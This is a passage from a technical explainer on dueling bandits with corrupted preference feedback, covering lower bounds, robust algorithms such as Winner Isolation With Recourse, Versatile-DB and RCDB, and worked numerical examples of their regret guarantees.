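Agarwal and colleagues prove the first bound with only two options. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time. Until its budget runs out, the adversary turns a third of A's wins into losses, so A appears to win 40% of the time. During this period, the learner sees the same results as it would if B beat A 60% of the time without corruption, so it must behave the same way in both cases.

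Corrupting a round takes 0.2 flips on average, so 100 flips last about 500 rounds, in which the learner fills 1,000 slots, two per round. Measured in choice probability, regret grows by 0.1 for every slot filled with B in the corrupted world and for every slot filled with A in the honest one. The regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of A's advantage. If A wins with probability ½ + g, a round takes 2g flips on average, and the two regrets also add up to 2g per round, so the worse of them is at least C/2. Knowing C, or even the adversary's exact method, doesn't help the learner. The adversary follows one fixed random rule, so it doesn't have to react to anything. According to Di and colleagues, an algorithm by Saha and Gaillard for a fixed list has a corruption term of order C, so against a weak adversary this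 bound can't be raised by more than a constant factor.

### Why more features cost more

Against a strong adversary, the loss also grows with the number of features. Di and colleagues show this with d options, one for each feature, where one option has utility 1/4 and the rest have utility 0. The link is linear with slope 1, so the good option beats any other 75% of the time, and in every other comparison each option wins half the time.

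The adversary knows which option is the good one. Until the learner has shown that option C times, the adversary corrupts the answer whenever it is compared with another option. This makes those comparisons coin tosses too, so the learner cannot tell the options apart.

With d = 20 and C = 100, the learner has filled 1,000 slots after 500 rounds, so at most ten options can have appeared at least 100 times. If the good option is one of the other ten, the learner still knows nothing about it. At least 900 slots then held an option worth 1/4 less than the good one, so the regret is at least 225. The general lower bound in this case is C(d − 2)/8, and the average regret over all choices of the good option is at least C(d − 2)/16.

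The factor of d arises because a strong adversary uses none of its budget while the learner searches among the bad options. A weak adversary would have to hide the good option in every round, so its budget would run out after a number of rounds that doesn't grow with d. These d options can also be treated as a fixed list, so a strong adversary can force a regret of order KC on a learner with K options, compared with C in Agarwal and colleagues' setting. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) works out the exact gap between strong and weak corruption for linear utilities and numerical rewards.

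The other term in the bound, d√T, is the regret from learning even without corruption. In this part of the proof, the options fill a ball of radius 1, and each of the d features raises or lowers utility by √(d/T)/20. This amount is too small for a learner to tell reliably from T comparisons which way every feature works, but large enough for the mistakes to add up to a regret of at least d√T/40.

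The factor 1/κ comes from a change of scale. Di and colleagues make the link κ times as steep and multiply every option's features by 1/κ. The choice probabilities stay the same, so the learner behaves as before, but the utilities and the regret are 1/κ times as large. With κ = 0.01, the same mistakes produce 100 times as much regret.

Di and colleagues' lower bound doesn't show that every learner's corruption term must include 1/κ under the logistic link, because the link in the proof is equally flat everywhere, whereas the logistic link is steepest at a tie. Their own algorithm for the logistic link still has 1/κ in its corruption term. They explain that a strong adversary can wait for saturated comparisons and flip those.

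*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proves a lower bound of order √(dT) + dC plus a term for delayed feedback. The delay term is dμ when delays are random with mean μ, and √(dΛ) when an adversary chooses delays that add up to Λ rounds. Oh describes the combined effect of delay and corruption as multiplicative, but the theorems support only the milder claim that the effects add, since the terms are summed in both the lower bound and the guarantee for Oh's algorithm.

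### Errors that shrink

Cheng and colleagues proved that when people's errors shrink over time, worst-case regret still grows like T^ρ for ρ above one half, even if the learner knows ρ. The one-dimensional case has a short proof.

Let the options be the numbers from −β to β, and let option a have utility θa − a²/2. In one world θ = β, and in the other θ = −β. The best option is a = θ, so the two worlds have opposite best options.

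1. The difference in utility between options a and a′ is θ(a − a′) − (a² − a′²)/2. Only the first part depends on the world.
2. Let the person's error be c = −θ(a − a′). The perceived difference is then (a′² − a²)/2, which is the same in both worlds. The answers have the same probabilities under any link, so the learner behaves the same way in both worlds.
3. Showing option a loses (a − θ)²/2 in utility. Averaged over the two worlds, that is (a² + β²)/2, which is at least β²/2.
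4. The learner shows two options per round, so its average regret over T rounds is at least Tβ².

The errors must also stay within their limit. The largest shift is 2β², which occurs when the learner compares β with −β. With T = 10,000, ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the limit falls from 1 in the first round to 10,000^(−0.25) = 0.1 in the last. Choosing β² = 0.05 keeps every shift within the limit, and the regret is then at least 10,000 × 0.05 = 500, compared with √T = 100. The learner can achieve exactly 500 by showing option 0 against itself in every round.

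In general, β² can be half the final limit, which gives a regret of at least T^ρ/2. For a million rounds this is about 15,800, while √T is 1,000. The argument depends only on the error still being large enough at the end to hide the difference between the two worlds, not on the much larger errors the person is allowed in the early rounds.

The example is even simpler with a linear utility θa, options from −1 to 1 and β = 0.05. The same error then turns every answer into a coin toss, and the average regret is 1,000 whichever options the learner shows.

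Cheng and colleagues state their bound with an extra factor of d, but the proof of that factor seems to have a gap. With d dimensions, the person's errors have to hide d signs, one for each coordinate of θ. The proof considers the signs one at a time and counts only the shift needed to hide one. A real answer depends on all the signs together, so a single shift has to cancel d terms at once and can need to be d times as large. To stay within the limit, β² would have to be d times smaller, and the argument above would again give T^ρ/2. In a related result cited by He and colleagues, for numerical rewards that are linear in d features and corrupted by at most ε per round, the near-optimal corruption term is √d·εT, not dεT. The growth with T still holds, but the factor of d on T^ρ needs another argument.

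The proof uses a new problem for each T, with differences in utility just small enough for the final errors to conceal, so the bound doesn't mean that regret on any particular problem keeps growing like T^ρ. If β² stays at 0.05, the person can no longer completely conceal the difference between β and −β after round 10,000, when the limit on errors drops below 0.1. The learner can then start to find out which is better.

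### The cost of not knowing C

A learner that doesn't know C faces a further difficulty against a strong adversary. For linear utilities and numerical rewards, He and colleagues proved that if such a learner's regret without corruption is at most R, then corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T on some problem. For a near-optimal learner, R is of order d√T, so corruption of order √T is enough.

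A version for comparisons shows why. Suppose a learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000 when nobody corrupts the answers.

1. In an honest world, A beats B 60% of the time. Each slot with B costs 0.1, so the learner shows B in at most 10,000 slots on average.
2. In another world, B beats A 60% of the time. Whenever the learner compares the two, the adversary turns a third of B's wins into losses. The learner sees what it would see in the honest world, so it again shows B in at most 10,000 slots.
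3. Each comparison of A and B takes 0.2 flips on average, so the adversary needs at most 2,000 flips, or one for every 500 rounds.
4. A is now the worse option, and it fills at least 1,990,000 of the 2 million slots. The regret is at least 199,000.

These figures are averages. If the adversary can never make more than 4,000 flips, the deception still lasts to the end at least half the time, and the average regret is at least 99,000.

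The better a learner does without corruption, the less it experiments, so it takes fewer flips to keep it wrong about which option is best. Agarwal and colleagues report that earlier algorithms for a fixed list of options, whose regret normally grows only like log T, can fail completely after a number of flips proportional to log T.

This trick works only if the adversary sees the pair. A weak adversary doesn't, so it would have to tamper with the comparison of A and B in all million rounds, which takes about 200,000 flips. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm can therefore do well without corruption and have regret that rises only in proportion to C, without knowing C. Di and colleagues note that a general method for adapting algorithms to an unknown C also works only against weak adversaries.

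Under the theorem of He and colleagues, a near-optimal learner need not fail as soon as C reaches √T. A learner can choose a tolerance in advance and treat it as if it were C. With a tolerance of √T, Di and colleagues' algorithm keeps its regret at order d√T, ignoring κ, for every C up to √T. But every near-optimal learner's regret becomes proportional to T when C reaches some larger multiple of √T.

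Setting a higher tolerance for corruption weakens the learner's regret guarantee even if no feedback is corrupted. The guarantee is of order d√T plus d times the tolerance, so over a million rounds, raising the tolerance from √T = 1,000 to T^0.75 ≈ 31,600 makes the guaranteed regret about 16 times as large.

The tradeoff is less severe when utility has a single smooth peak. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm can have regret of order √T without corruption and sublinear regret with it, as long as the total shift grows more slowly than T^0.75. The theorem by He and colleagues doesn't rule this out because it concerns linear utilities. Near a smooth peak, an option at distance s from the best one loses only about s² in utility, but hiding the slope over that distance takes a shift proportional to s. A learner can therefore experiment at distance T^(−1/4) in every round for a total regret of about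 √T, while an adversary would need shifts adding up to about T^(3/4) to make those experiments useless. Cheng and colleagues also proved that tuning this algorithm to withstand more corruption makes it perform worse on some problem without corruption.

### Are ordinary mistakes this bad?

Agarwal and colleagues have click fraud and fake reviews in mind, where a worst-case analysis makes sense. Cheng and colleagues call it over-pessimistic to assume that ordinary people's answers are fully adversarial. Unlike someone who taps the wrong button, the adversaries in these proofs know which option is best, and those who fool a learner for a million rounds also know that it rarely experiments.

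The number of mistakes therefore predicts the added regret poorly. If 5% of answers are flipped at random, a million rounds contain about 50,000 flips. With d = 10, a worst-case term of dC would be 500,000 and would keep growing in proportion to T. But random flips at this rate flatten the link function only a little, so the learner needs about 1.23 times as many comparisons of nearly tied options, and its regret can still grow like √T.

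The proof for shrinking errors is closer to ordinary life, because annotators can make the error in it without malice, by overlooking one thing that matters. Suppose they compare two equally well-written answers, only one of which is factually correct. If they can't check the facts, they choose as if the answers were equally good. Their error exactly cancels the value of accuracy, as c cancels θ(a − a′), so no learner can discover from these choices that accuracy matters. If the annotators never learn to check facts, then ρ = 1 and the regret grows in proportion to T.

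For errors that do shrink, the loss in each round can be very small. In the example with 10,000 rounds, the best and worst options differ by only 0.1 in utility. Under the logistic link, a person who judged them without error would pick the better one 52.5% of the time. The regret of 500 is five times √T = 100, but it comes from showing options that this person could hardly tell apart from the best one.

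## Finding the best of a fixed list of options

Suppose a learner has a list of K options and assumes only that one of them is the Condorcet winner, which beats each of the others more than half the time. An option's gap, g, is the probability that the winner beats it, minus one half, so showing the option once adds g to the regret. If nobody corrupts the answers, good algorithms have a regret of order (log T)/g for each inferior option. Flipping a few well-chosen answers makes several of these algorithms fail completely.

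### Why standard algorithms fail

Agarwal and colleagues theoretically analyzed how four well-known algorithms perform against the adversary from their lower bound. Option A beats option B in 60% of comparisons, but the adversary flips a third of A's wins, so B appears to win 60% of the time.

The oldest of the four, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, permanently removes an option once the comparisons show with high confidence that another is better. Ignoring constants, this takes (log T)/g² comparisons, or about 1,400 when T is a million. Hiding A's advantage takes 0.2 flips per comparison, so about 280 flips get A removed. The adversary can then stop, because the learner shows B twice in every remaining round and ends with a regret of nearly 200,000. Beat the Mean, a later algorithm by Yue and Joachims, also removes options permanently and fails in the same way. In general, (log T)/g flips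 are enough to make regret grow in proportion to T.

The other two algorithms, RUCB and RMED, never eliminate an option, but they are also vulnerable because anyone who knows the past results can predict which pair they will show next. The adversary therefore corrupts only the rounds that compare A with B. Both algorithms limit regret by comparing the apparent loser with the apparent winner only about log T/g² times, so 280 flips are again enough to last the whole run. A robust learner has to keep every option available and also choose its pairs partly at random.

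### Winner Isolation With Recourse

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, Winner Isolation With Recourse, keeps one option as the current champion and tests it against random challengers. It divides the rounds into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the previous one.

1. At the start of an epoch, the learner gives each option a weight of 1 divided by the square of its estimated gap. All the estimates start at ½, so the weights are equal at first.
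2. In each round, it draws a challenger with probability proportional to its weight and shows it alongside the champion. The draw may pick the champion itself.
3. If the challenger has now won more than half of all its comparisons with the champion since the first round, it becomes the champion.
4. At the end of epoch m, the learner estimates every gap again, using only that epoch's results. The new estimate is roughly one half minus the option's win rate as a challenger, but never less than 2^(−m). If one option was champion for at least half of the epoch, only results against that option count.

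Suppose A is the winner, B and C have gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, and the estimates are accurate. When the minimum estimate is 1/32, the weights are 1,024 for A, 100 for B and 25 for C. The learner then shows A against itself in 89% of rounds. In the next epoch the minimum halves, which quadruples A's weight and raises the share to 97%.

No estimated gap can exceed ½, so no weight falls below 4, and an option that looked bad because of flips is always tested again. Using only data from the latest epoch also limits the effect of flips, since a fixed number of them matters less as the epochs grow.

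### Three options and a few flips

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. In a scaled-down version with short epochs, A is the champion, the weights are still equal, and A has won 13 of its 21 comparisons with B. If the adversary flips three of those wins, the learner records 10 wins and 11 losses, and B becomes the champion. A weak adversary, who acts before the learner draws the challenger, needs about nine flips to get the same result, because the learner draws B in only one round in three.

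When the adversary stops, A trails B by one win and must lead by one to become champion again. A gains 0.2 wins on B per comparison on average, so this takes about 10 comparisons, or 30 rounds. While B is champion, each round adds an extra 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 3. C is also compared with B about ten times and wins 20% of the time, instead of the 30% it would win against A. If A is champion for at least half of the epoch, these results don't affect C's estimated gap. Otherwise the estimate is too high until the learner replaces it at the end of the next epoch.

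The same attack requires more flips later. After another 500 uncorrupted comparisons, A leads B by about 100. Each flip that reaches the learner changes the lead by two, so the adversary now needs about 50 flips.

### The regret bound and which flips count

With high probability, the algorithm's regret is at most of the following order, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors:

K²C/g_min + K² Σ 1/g² + Σ log T/g

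The sums run over the inferior options, and g_min is the smallest gap. Here C counts only flips in comparisons that include the Condorcet winner, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

Flips between B and C don't count because at worst they replace one wrong champion with another, and they can't keep A from being champion. While A is champion, the learner never compares B with C. While B is champion, comparing it with C gives no information about how either does against A, so the proof already treats the result as corrupted. A replaces B once it comes up as challenger with a better record against B, and that record includes no comparisons with C.

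The first term is large because the effects of the flips multiply. C flips can make A lose its place, or fail to regain it, in up to about 4C/g_min comparisons. After each of these, A takes about K rounds to come up again. Each of those rounds can distort the estimated gaps of the other options, which adds another factor of K.

The constants are also very large. The epoch lengths include a factor of 2,304 times a logarithm, so with three options, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the first epoch lasts more than 300,000 rounds. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the weights would stay equal for all million rounds, and the regret would be about 100,000 even without flips. Agarwal and colleagues report no experiments, and a practical version would need much shorter epochs.

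### Two bandit learners playing each other

A simpler approach, which Ailon and colleagues called Sparring, uses two ordinary bandit learners. In each round, each learner picks an option, and the person chooses between them. The learner whose option loses records a loss of 1, and the other records 0. Each learner then updates as if it had played a slot machine by itself.

Ailon and colleagues analysed this two-learner method for options with utilities. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) showed that it works for any pairwise preferences. Their proof, which takes only a few lines, compares the left learner's pick x and the right learner's pick y with a fixed option k.

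1. The left learner's expected regret in this round is the probability that y beats x, minus the probability that y beats k.
2. The right learner's is the probability that x beats y, minus the probability that x beats k.
3. Exactly one of x and y wins, so the two regrets add up to 1 minus the probabilities that y beats k and that x beats k.
4. This equals the probability that k beats x, minus one half, plus the probability that k beats y, minus one half. When k is the Condorcet winner, that is the summed regret of the dueling bandit.

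In the example above, suppose the left learner picks B and the right learner picks C. B beats C 80% of the time, while A would beat C 70% of the time, so the left learner's regret is −0.1. C beats B 20% of the time, while A would beat B 60% of the time, so the right learner's regret is 0.4. The total is 0.3, which is the gap of B plus the gap of C, because the probability that B beats C cancels out.

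Each learner faces an opponent who is also learning, so the payouts of its machines keep changing, but most algorithms with logarithmic regret assume fixed payouts. In experiments reported in *Tsallis-INF* (2018), by Zimmert and Seldin, standard methods such as UCB and Thompson sampling sometimes had almost linear regret in such an environment. The paper's algorithm can handle changing payouts and still has logarithmic regret when one option stays ahead by a fixed margin. Saha and Gaillard's Versatile-DB uses two copies of it.

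Each copy keeps an estimated total loss L for every option. When the option it picked loses, the copy adds 1 divided by the probability of picking that option to the option's total, so a loss by an option with a 2% chance of being picked adds 50. This makes the totals correct on average, even though the copy sees only the result for the option it picked. In round t, it picks each option with probability proportional to t/(L − x)², where x is a number below all the totals that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

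A rough calculation shows why regret is logarithmic. Once the opponent nearly always shows A, an option with gap g falls behind A by g per round, or by gt after t rounds. The probability of showing it in round t is then of order t/(gt)² = 1/(g²t). Summed over T rounds, this gives about (log T)/g² appearances. Each adds g to the regret, so the total is of order (log T)/g.

### Why corruption fits the same analysis

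The guarantee for each learner holds for any sequence of losses, so it doesn't matter whether the losses come from honest answers, a changing opponent or an adversary. Regret can therefore be measured in two ways, on the corrupted answers or on the true ones. Saha and Gaillard measure regret as half the sum of the two gaps. Leaving out small terms, the argument is:

1. Regret on the corrupted answers is at most a constant times the sum of √(p/t) over all rounds and inferior options, where p is the probability of picking the option in round t.
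2. Each √(p/t) is at most a small multiple of gp plus a larger multiple of 1/(gt). With suitable multiples, the gp terms add up to half the true regret, and the others add up to a total M of order Σ log T/g.
3. The corrupted regret is therefore at most half the true regret plus M.
4. Regret depends only on how the winner would do against the options shown, so C flips in the winner's comparisons change it by at most C. The true regret is thus at most the corrupted regret plus C.
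5. Combining steps 3 and 4, the true regret is at most 2M + 2C.

With three options, gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, and a million rounds, the bound including constants is about 1,085 + 2C, so a hundred flips raise it by less than a fifth.

For ten options with a smallest gap of 0.1, each flip adds about 1,000 to the bound for Winner Isolation With Recourse, even ignoring constants. It adds only 2 to the bound for Versatile-DB, or 4 if both losses count in full. The Versatile-DB bound also has no K² Σ 1/g² term. Agarwal and colleagues had asked whether the division by g_min was unavoidable, and this result shows that it can be avoided for average regret.

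However, Versatile-DB's bound covers only average regret, while the older bound holds with high probability. Both assume a weak adversary. If the learner picks an option 1% of the time, a flip against that option counts 100 times when it reaches the learner. A weak adversary's flip has only a 1% chance of reaching the learner, so it counts once on average. A strong adversary can wait until the learner picks the option, so its flip counts 100 times.

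Saha and Gaillard compared Versatile-DB with RUCB, RMED and two other algorithms on simulated preferences among ten options, averaging over 20 runs. Versatile-DB generally had the lowest regret, though a method based on Thompson sampling sometimes came close. Versatile-DB also did best when 20% or 40% of the answers, chosen at random, were flipped.

These experiments don't test resistance to an adversary, because random flips leave the winner unchanged and only shrink every gap, to 60% of its size at a flip rate of 20% and to 20% of its size at a flip rate of 40%. The 2C term is useless here because the number of flips grows with T. Treating the smaller gaps as the true ones instead gives a leading term about 2.8 times as large at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as large at 40%. The comparison also leaves out Winner Isolation With Recourse and the targeted flips that make RUCB and RMED fail.

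### Preferences that change in every round

In the models so far, the same probabilities generate every honest answer. But the films people prefer may depend on the day or the hour. The most cautious model lets the probabilities change arbitrarily from one round to the next, so there are no fixed preferences for an adversary to corrupt.

Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot studied this problem for options with utilities in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (2016). Their algorithm, REX3, has a regret of at most order √(KT log K) compared with the best fixed option, and no algorithm can do better than order √(KT). Saha and Gaillard use two learners to achieve a regret of 4√(KT) + 1 for arbitrary preferences, even if no option has a utility. However, their regret compares a fixed option with whatever the learner shows, so low regret means little when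 preferences form a cycle. For example, in a three-way cycle with equal win rates, a learner that picks at random has zero average regret against every option.

Requiring a Condorcet winner would force the adversary to favour the same option in every round, which defeats the purpose of the model. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) therefore uses the Borda score, an option's chance of beating another option drawn at random. An option with the highest total Borda score always exists, and regret is the gap between that option's score and the average score of the two options shown.

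The Dueling-EXP3 algorithm draws both options independently, using the same probabilities. If the first option wins, the learner adds 1/(K × p × q) to that option's total, where K is the number of options, and p and q are the probabilities of drawing the first option and its opponent. Dividing by q makes rare opponents count as much as common ones, so the total is correct on average. An option's probability in the next round grows exponentially with its total, and the learner mixes in a small chance of a uniform draw, which is 2.8% with ten options and a million rounds.

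The regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and Saha and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) on some problem. In their example, half of the K options are good and half are bad. A good option beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except for one special good option, which does so with probability 0.9 + e for a small e. When two good options or two bad options are compared, each wins half the time.

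To find the special option, the learner has to compare good options with bad ones, because comparing good options with each other doesn't reveal it. Each such comparison adds about 0.2 to the regret, since bad options have a Borda score of 0.3 instead of 0.7. Ignoring constants, the learner needs 1/e² of these comparisons for each good option, for a total regret of K/e². If it doesn't search, it probably settles on the wrong good option, and its regret is about eT. The two amounts are equal when e = (K/T)^(1/3), which makes each K^(1/3) T^(2/3). For ten options and a million rounds this is about 21,500, while √(KT) is about 3,200. Dueling-EXP3 has a much weaker guarantee of about 171,000, compared with a regret of about 200,000 for showing random pairs in this example.

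The preferences in this example never change, so the higher rate comes from the Borda score, not the adversary. A learner looking for a Condorcet winner can test its leading options against each other, but their Borda scores may depend entirely on how they do against bad options.

If one option's running average Borda score always exceeds every other option's by at least g, a learner can achieve regret of order (K/g²) log T. It shows random pairs until it is confident which option leads, then shows only that option. Committing permanently is safe only because the lead is assumed to last.

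### Later extensions

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) compares the learner with a best option that changes over time. If there are L significant changes in the best option, the regret bound is of order (LK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), so it doubles when L is eight times as large. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input.

In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) let the pair shown affect what happens next, as when a recommendation changes what a user looks for afterwards. Regret still grows like T^(2/3), where T is now the number of episodes, but with H steps per episode it is H^(1/3) times as large as it would be without this effect. In their hardest example, the comparisons that reveal the best option also lead to worse situations for the rest of the episode.

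Some systems show more than two options and learn only which one the person picked. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) handles this by filling all the slots with copies of the two options that Versatile-DB selects. This keeps Versatile-DB's regret guarantees up to a constant factor but gains nothing from the extra slots.

Akash and colleagues also propose an algorithm for Borda scores that is meant to work whether preferences are fixed or changing. It first assumes that preferences are fixed, eliminates options and commits to the best one. It then makes occasional random comparisons and switches to a version of Dueling-EXP3 if the results differ too much from earlier ones.

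The claimed regret of order T^(2/3) under changing preferences appears to be wrong, because the algorithm makes too few random comparisons after it commits to an option. With three options and 100 million rounds, it makes only about 38 in the second half of the run, but its alarm goes off only when there is a discrepancy of at least 49 wins on a single pair. Suppose A's Borda score leads B's by 0.2 in the first half and trails it by 0.6 in the second. The algorithm commits to A early and almost certainly never detects the change, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

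## Learning from options described by features

The algorithms for a fixed list learn about each option separately, so their regret grows with the number of options. This is impractical for a food-delivery app with 10,000 restaurants, especially if the list changes from hour to hour. But the app usually has information about each restaurant, such as its prices and delivery times. If people's preferences depend on these features, an answer about one pair of restaurants also helps predict preferences among the others.

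### The linear utility model

In the linear model, each option has d features, which the learner knows. Its utility is a weighted sum of these features, φ·θ, where φ lists the features and θ lists their coefficients, which the learner doesn't know. The difference in utility between two options is Δ = z·θ, where z is the difference between their feature vectors.

Suppose the features are cheapness and speed, and a person's coefficients are 2 and 1. A restaurant with features (0.6, 0.2) has a utility of 1.4, and one with features (0.2, 0.5) has a utility of 0.9. The difference is 0.5, so under the logistic link the person picks the first restaurant 62% of the time. The learner has to estimate only the two coefficients, however many restaurants there are. It can then rank a restaurant that nobody has ordered from yet.

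The features can also depend on a context, such as the time of day or the prompt given to a language model. Di and colleagues let a new context arrive in every round and measure regret against the best option in that context. They assume that feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, so utility differences lie between −2B and 2B.

The linear model is wrong for someone who, for example, cares about speed only when the food is cheap, unless the learner adds a feature for that combination. For numerical rewards, He and colleagues treat this kind of error as corruption. If the linear model is off by up to ε in every round, C is εT. With ten features, a million rounds and ε = 0.01, a corruption term of dC is 100,000, and it grows in proportion to T.

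### Estimating the coefficients

The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the recorded answers most probable. Let y be 1 if the learner sees a win for the first option and 0 otherwise. With a weight w on each answer, the estimate solves

λθ + Σ w(σ(z·θ) − y)z = 0

where the sum runs over past rounds. Each term is the gap between the predicted and the recorded answer, multiplied by the difference in features. Apart from the small first term, the best fit is the one at which these gaps cancel out for every feature. If every pair differs only in cheapness, by 1, and the cheaper restaurant wins 73% of the time, the estimated coefficient is about 1. The first term keeps the estimate finite when one side has won every comparison.

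The learner records which differences in features it has tested in a d × d matrix, Σ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix and grows by κw·zzᵀ after each comparison, where κ is the smallest slope of the link. The uncertainty of a pair is s = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). It is small if the learner has often compared options that differ in the same way, even if it has never shown this pair.

### RCDB

Di and colleagues call their algorithm RCDB, for "Robust Contextual Dueling Bandit". It is designed for a strong adversary. In each round, the learner:

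1. fits the coefficients to all past answers, using their weights;
2. observes the context and calculates each option's estimated utility û;
3. shows the pair (a, b) with the highest û(a) + û(b) + βs, where s is the pair's uncertainty and β is a constant that sets how much the learner explores;
4. records the answer, flipped or not, and gives it the weight min(1, α/s), where α is another constant.

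An answer's weight never changes. It depends only on the pair, not on the answer, so RCDB does not detect flipped answers. Honest and dishonest answers about an unfamiliar kind of difference get the same low weight.

To motivate the weight, the paper argues that a less certain prediction makes an answer less credible, using an approximation for the variance of the predicted probability. The proof doesn't need this approximation. It relies only on the fact that the weight limits the effect of each flip:

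1. A flip changes y by 1, so it changes the sum in the equation above by wz, apart from its sign.
2. The proof measures the size of a vector v by √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). On this scale, the change has size ws. Since w is at most α/s, the size is at most α.
3. Later comparisons only add to Σ, so they can only reduce this size.
4. C flips therefore change the sum by at most αC in total.

The link has a slope of at least κ, so a change in the sum causes at most an equally large error in the estimate, with the error measured on the matching scale √(vᵀΣv). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coefficients lie within a distance β of the estimate on that scale, where

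β = √λ·B + αC + √(d·log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ)

The first part accounts for the bias from the λ term, the second for flips, and the third for ordinary randomness in people's choices. The resulting confidence region is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the learner has explored well and wide in the others. For any pair, the estimated utility difference is within βs of the true one.

This proof has a small gap. The slope is guaranteed to be at least κ only if the vector of estimated coefficients has length at most B, and the algorithm doesn't enforce that. A standard fix is to project the estimate back into the allowed range, which at most doubles the radius of the region.

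### A flip in each of two directions

Suppose there are two features, price and speed, and every pair of restaurants differs by 1 in exactly one of them. Let λ = 1, κ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. The app has often compared cheap restaurants with expensive ones, but rarely fast ones with slow ones. An adversary flips one answer about price and one about speed.

| | Cheapness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier comparisons | 1,800 | 200 |
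| Their total weight | 990 | 30 |
| Entry in the matrix Σ | 1 + 0.1 × 990 = 100 | 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 |
| Uncertainty s | 1/√100 = 0.1 | 1/√4 = 0.5 |
| Weight of the new answer | 1 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 |
| Largest change in the coefficient if the flipped answer had full weight | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Largest change with RCDB's weight | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| That change divided by the uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At full weight, the flip about speed could do 25 times as much damage as the flip about cheapness. The weight reduces this to five times. The speed coefficient can still move further than the cheapness coefficient, but the learner already treats it as five times as uncertain, so both flips use up the same share of the confidence region.

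The disadvantage is slower learning. The first answer about speed has a weight of only 0.1, and the weight rises gradually as the matrix grows. It takes 200 comparisons to collect as much information as 30 would provide at full weight.

Oh uses the same kind of weight and warns that such methods could filter out legitimate feedback from minorities as if it were noise. RCDB doesn't give a lower weight to answers that disagree with the majority. But if a feature matters only to a small group and few comparisons test it, answers about that feature count for less.

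### From the confidence region to a regret bound

RCDB picks pairs in essentially the same way as GINOP, and the same cancellation shows that the regret of a round is at most 2βs. The rest of the proof bounds the total uncertainty over all rounds, treating answers with full weight separately from the others. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

1. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty of similar pairs later on. As a result, the sum of ws² over all rounds is at most of order d/κ, however many rounds there are.
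2. In rounds with full weight, w = 1, so the squares of the uncertainties add up to at most d/κ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves add up to at most √(dT/κ).
3. In the other rounds, w = α/s, so s = ws²/α. These uncertainties add up to at most d/(ακ).
4. The learner sets α = √d/(C√κ). Then αC = √(d/κ), so β is also of order √(d/κ) and doesn't grow with C.
5. Multiplying β by the two sums gives d√T/κ + dC/κ.

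The flips therefore do not widen the confidence region. They harm the learner through the rounds with reduced weight, which give it less information than rounds at full weight. The result matches the general lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

He et al. introduced this weight for numerical rewards. They explain that without it, a single corrupted answer can widen the region by a constant amount, so C of them can widen it by an amount of order C. The wider region affects every round, which multiplies the corruption term by √T, from order dC to order dC√T. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, dC is 1,000 and dC√T is a million.

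For a fixed, finite set of options, another remedy is to show a carefully chosen selection enough times that no direction remains uncertain. This doesn't work when the options change every round, because the learner may not see the same ones again.

### Choosing a tolerance

The formula for α contains C, so when C is unknown, Di and colleagues replace it with the learner's chosen tolerance. A higher tolerance makes learning slower. In the example with two features, α = 0.1 corresponds to a tolerance of about 45 flips. Raising the tolerance to about 450 lowers α to 0.01, and the learner then needs 2,000 comparisons about speed instead of 200 to collect the same information.

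If the number of flips exceeds the tolerance, the theorem guarantees only that regret is at most of order T, which is true of any learner. The true coefficients may then lie outside the confidence region. The learner may wrongly rule out the best option and stop showing it, so it never collects the answers that would correct the mistake.

This need not happen as soon as the number of flips passes the tolerance, because each flip still has an effect of at most α. With twice the tolerated number of flips, the region would have to be wider by √(d/κ), which is less than the part of β that allows for ordinary randomness. The learner's performance may therefore decline gradually beyond the tolerance, even though the guarantee no longer holds there.

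### RCDB-S

RCDB uses the smallest slope, κ, for every comparison, even when the two options are nearly tied and the logistic link is at its steepest. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues, RCDB-S, estimates the slope for each pair it shows:

1. It calculates the largest plausible utility difference of the pair, which is the size of the estimated difference plus βs.
2. It takes the slope of the logistic link at that difference, or κ if that is larger. This is a cautious estimate, because the true difference is probably smaller and the true slope steeper.
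3. It builds a second matrix in the same way as Σ, but with these slopes in place of κ, and uses it to measure uncertainty when it picks pairs.

Suppose B = 5, and the learner is confident that a pair differs by at most 1. The slope at a difference of 1 is 0.197, while κ is 0.000045, so the comparison adds about 4,300 times as much to the second matrix as to the first.

The proof relies on the fact that a learner with low regret mostly compares nearly tied options, where the slope is close to 1/4. Regret therefore appears on both sides of an inequality, and solving for it gives a bound of order

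dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ)

Zhang and colleagues write that earlier work on logistic bandits, where the learner shows one option per round, used local slopes to move the worst-case slope out of the leading term. The table compares the bounds for RCDB and RCDB-S with ten features, again without constants and logarithms.

| | RCDB, B = 1 | RCDB-S, B = 1 | RCDB, B = 5 | RCDB-S, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
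| Multiplier of √T | 95 | 10 | 220,000 | 112 |
| Added by each flip | 95 | 95 | 220,000 | 1.1 million |
| Fixed term | none | 10,000 | none | 1.2 trillion |

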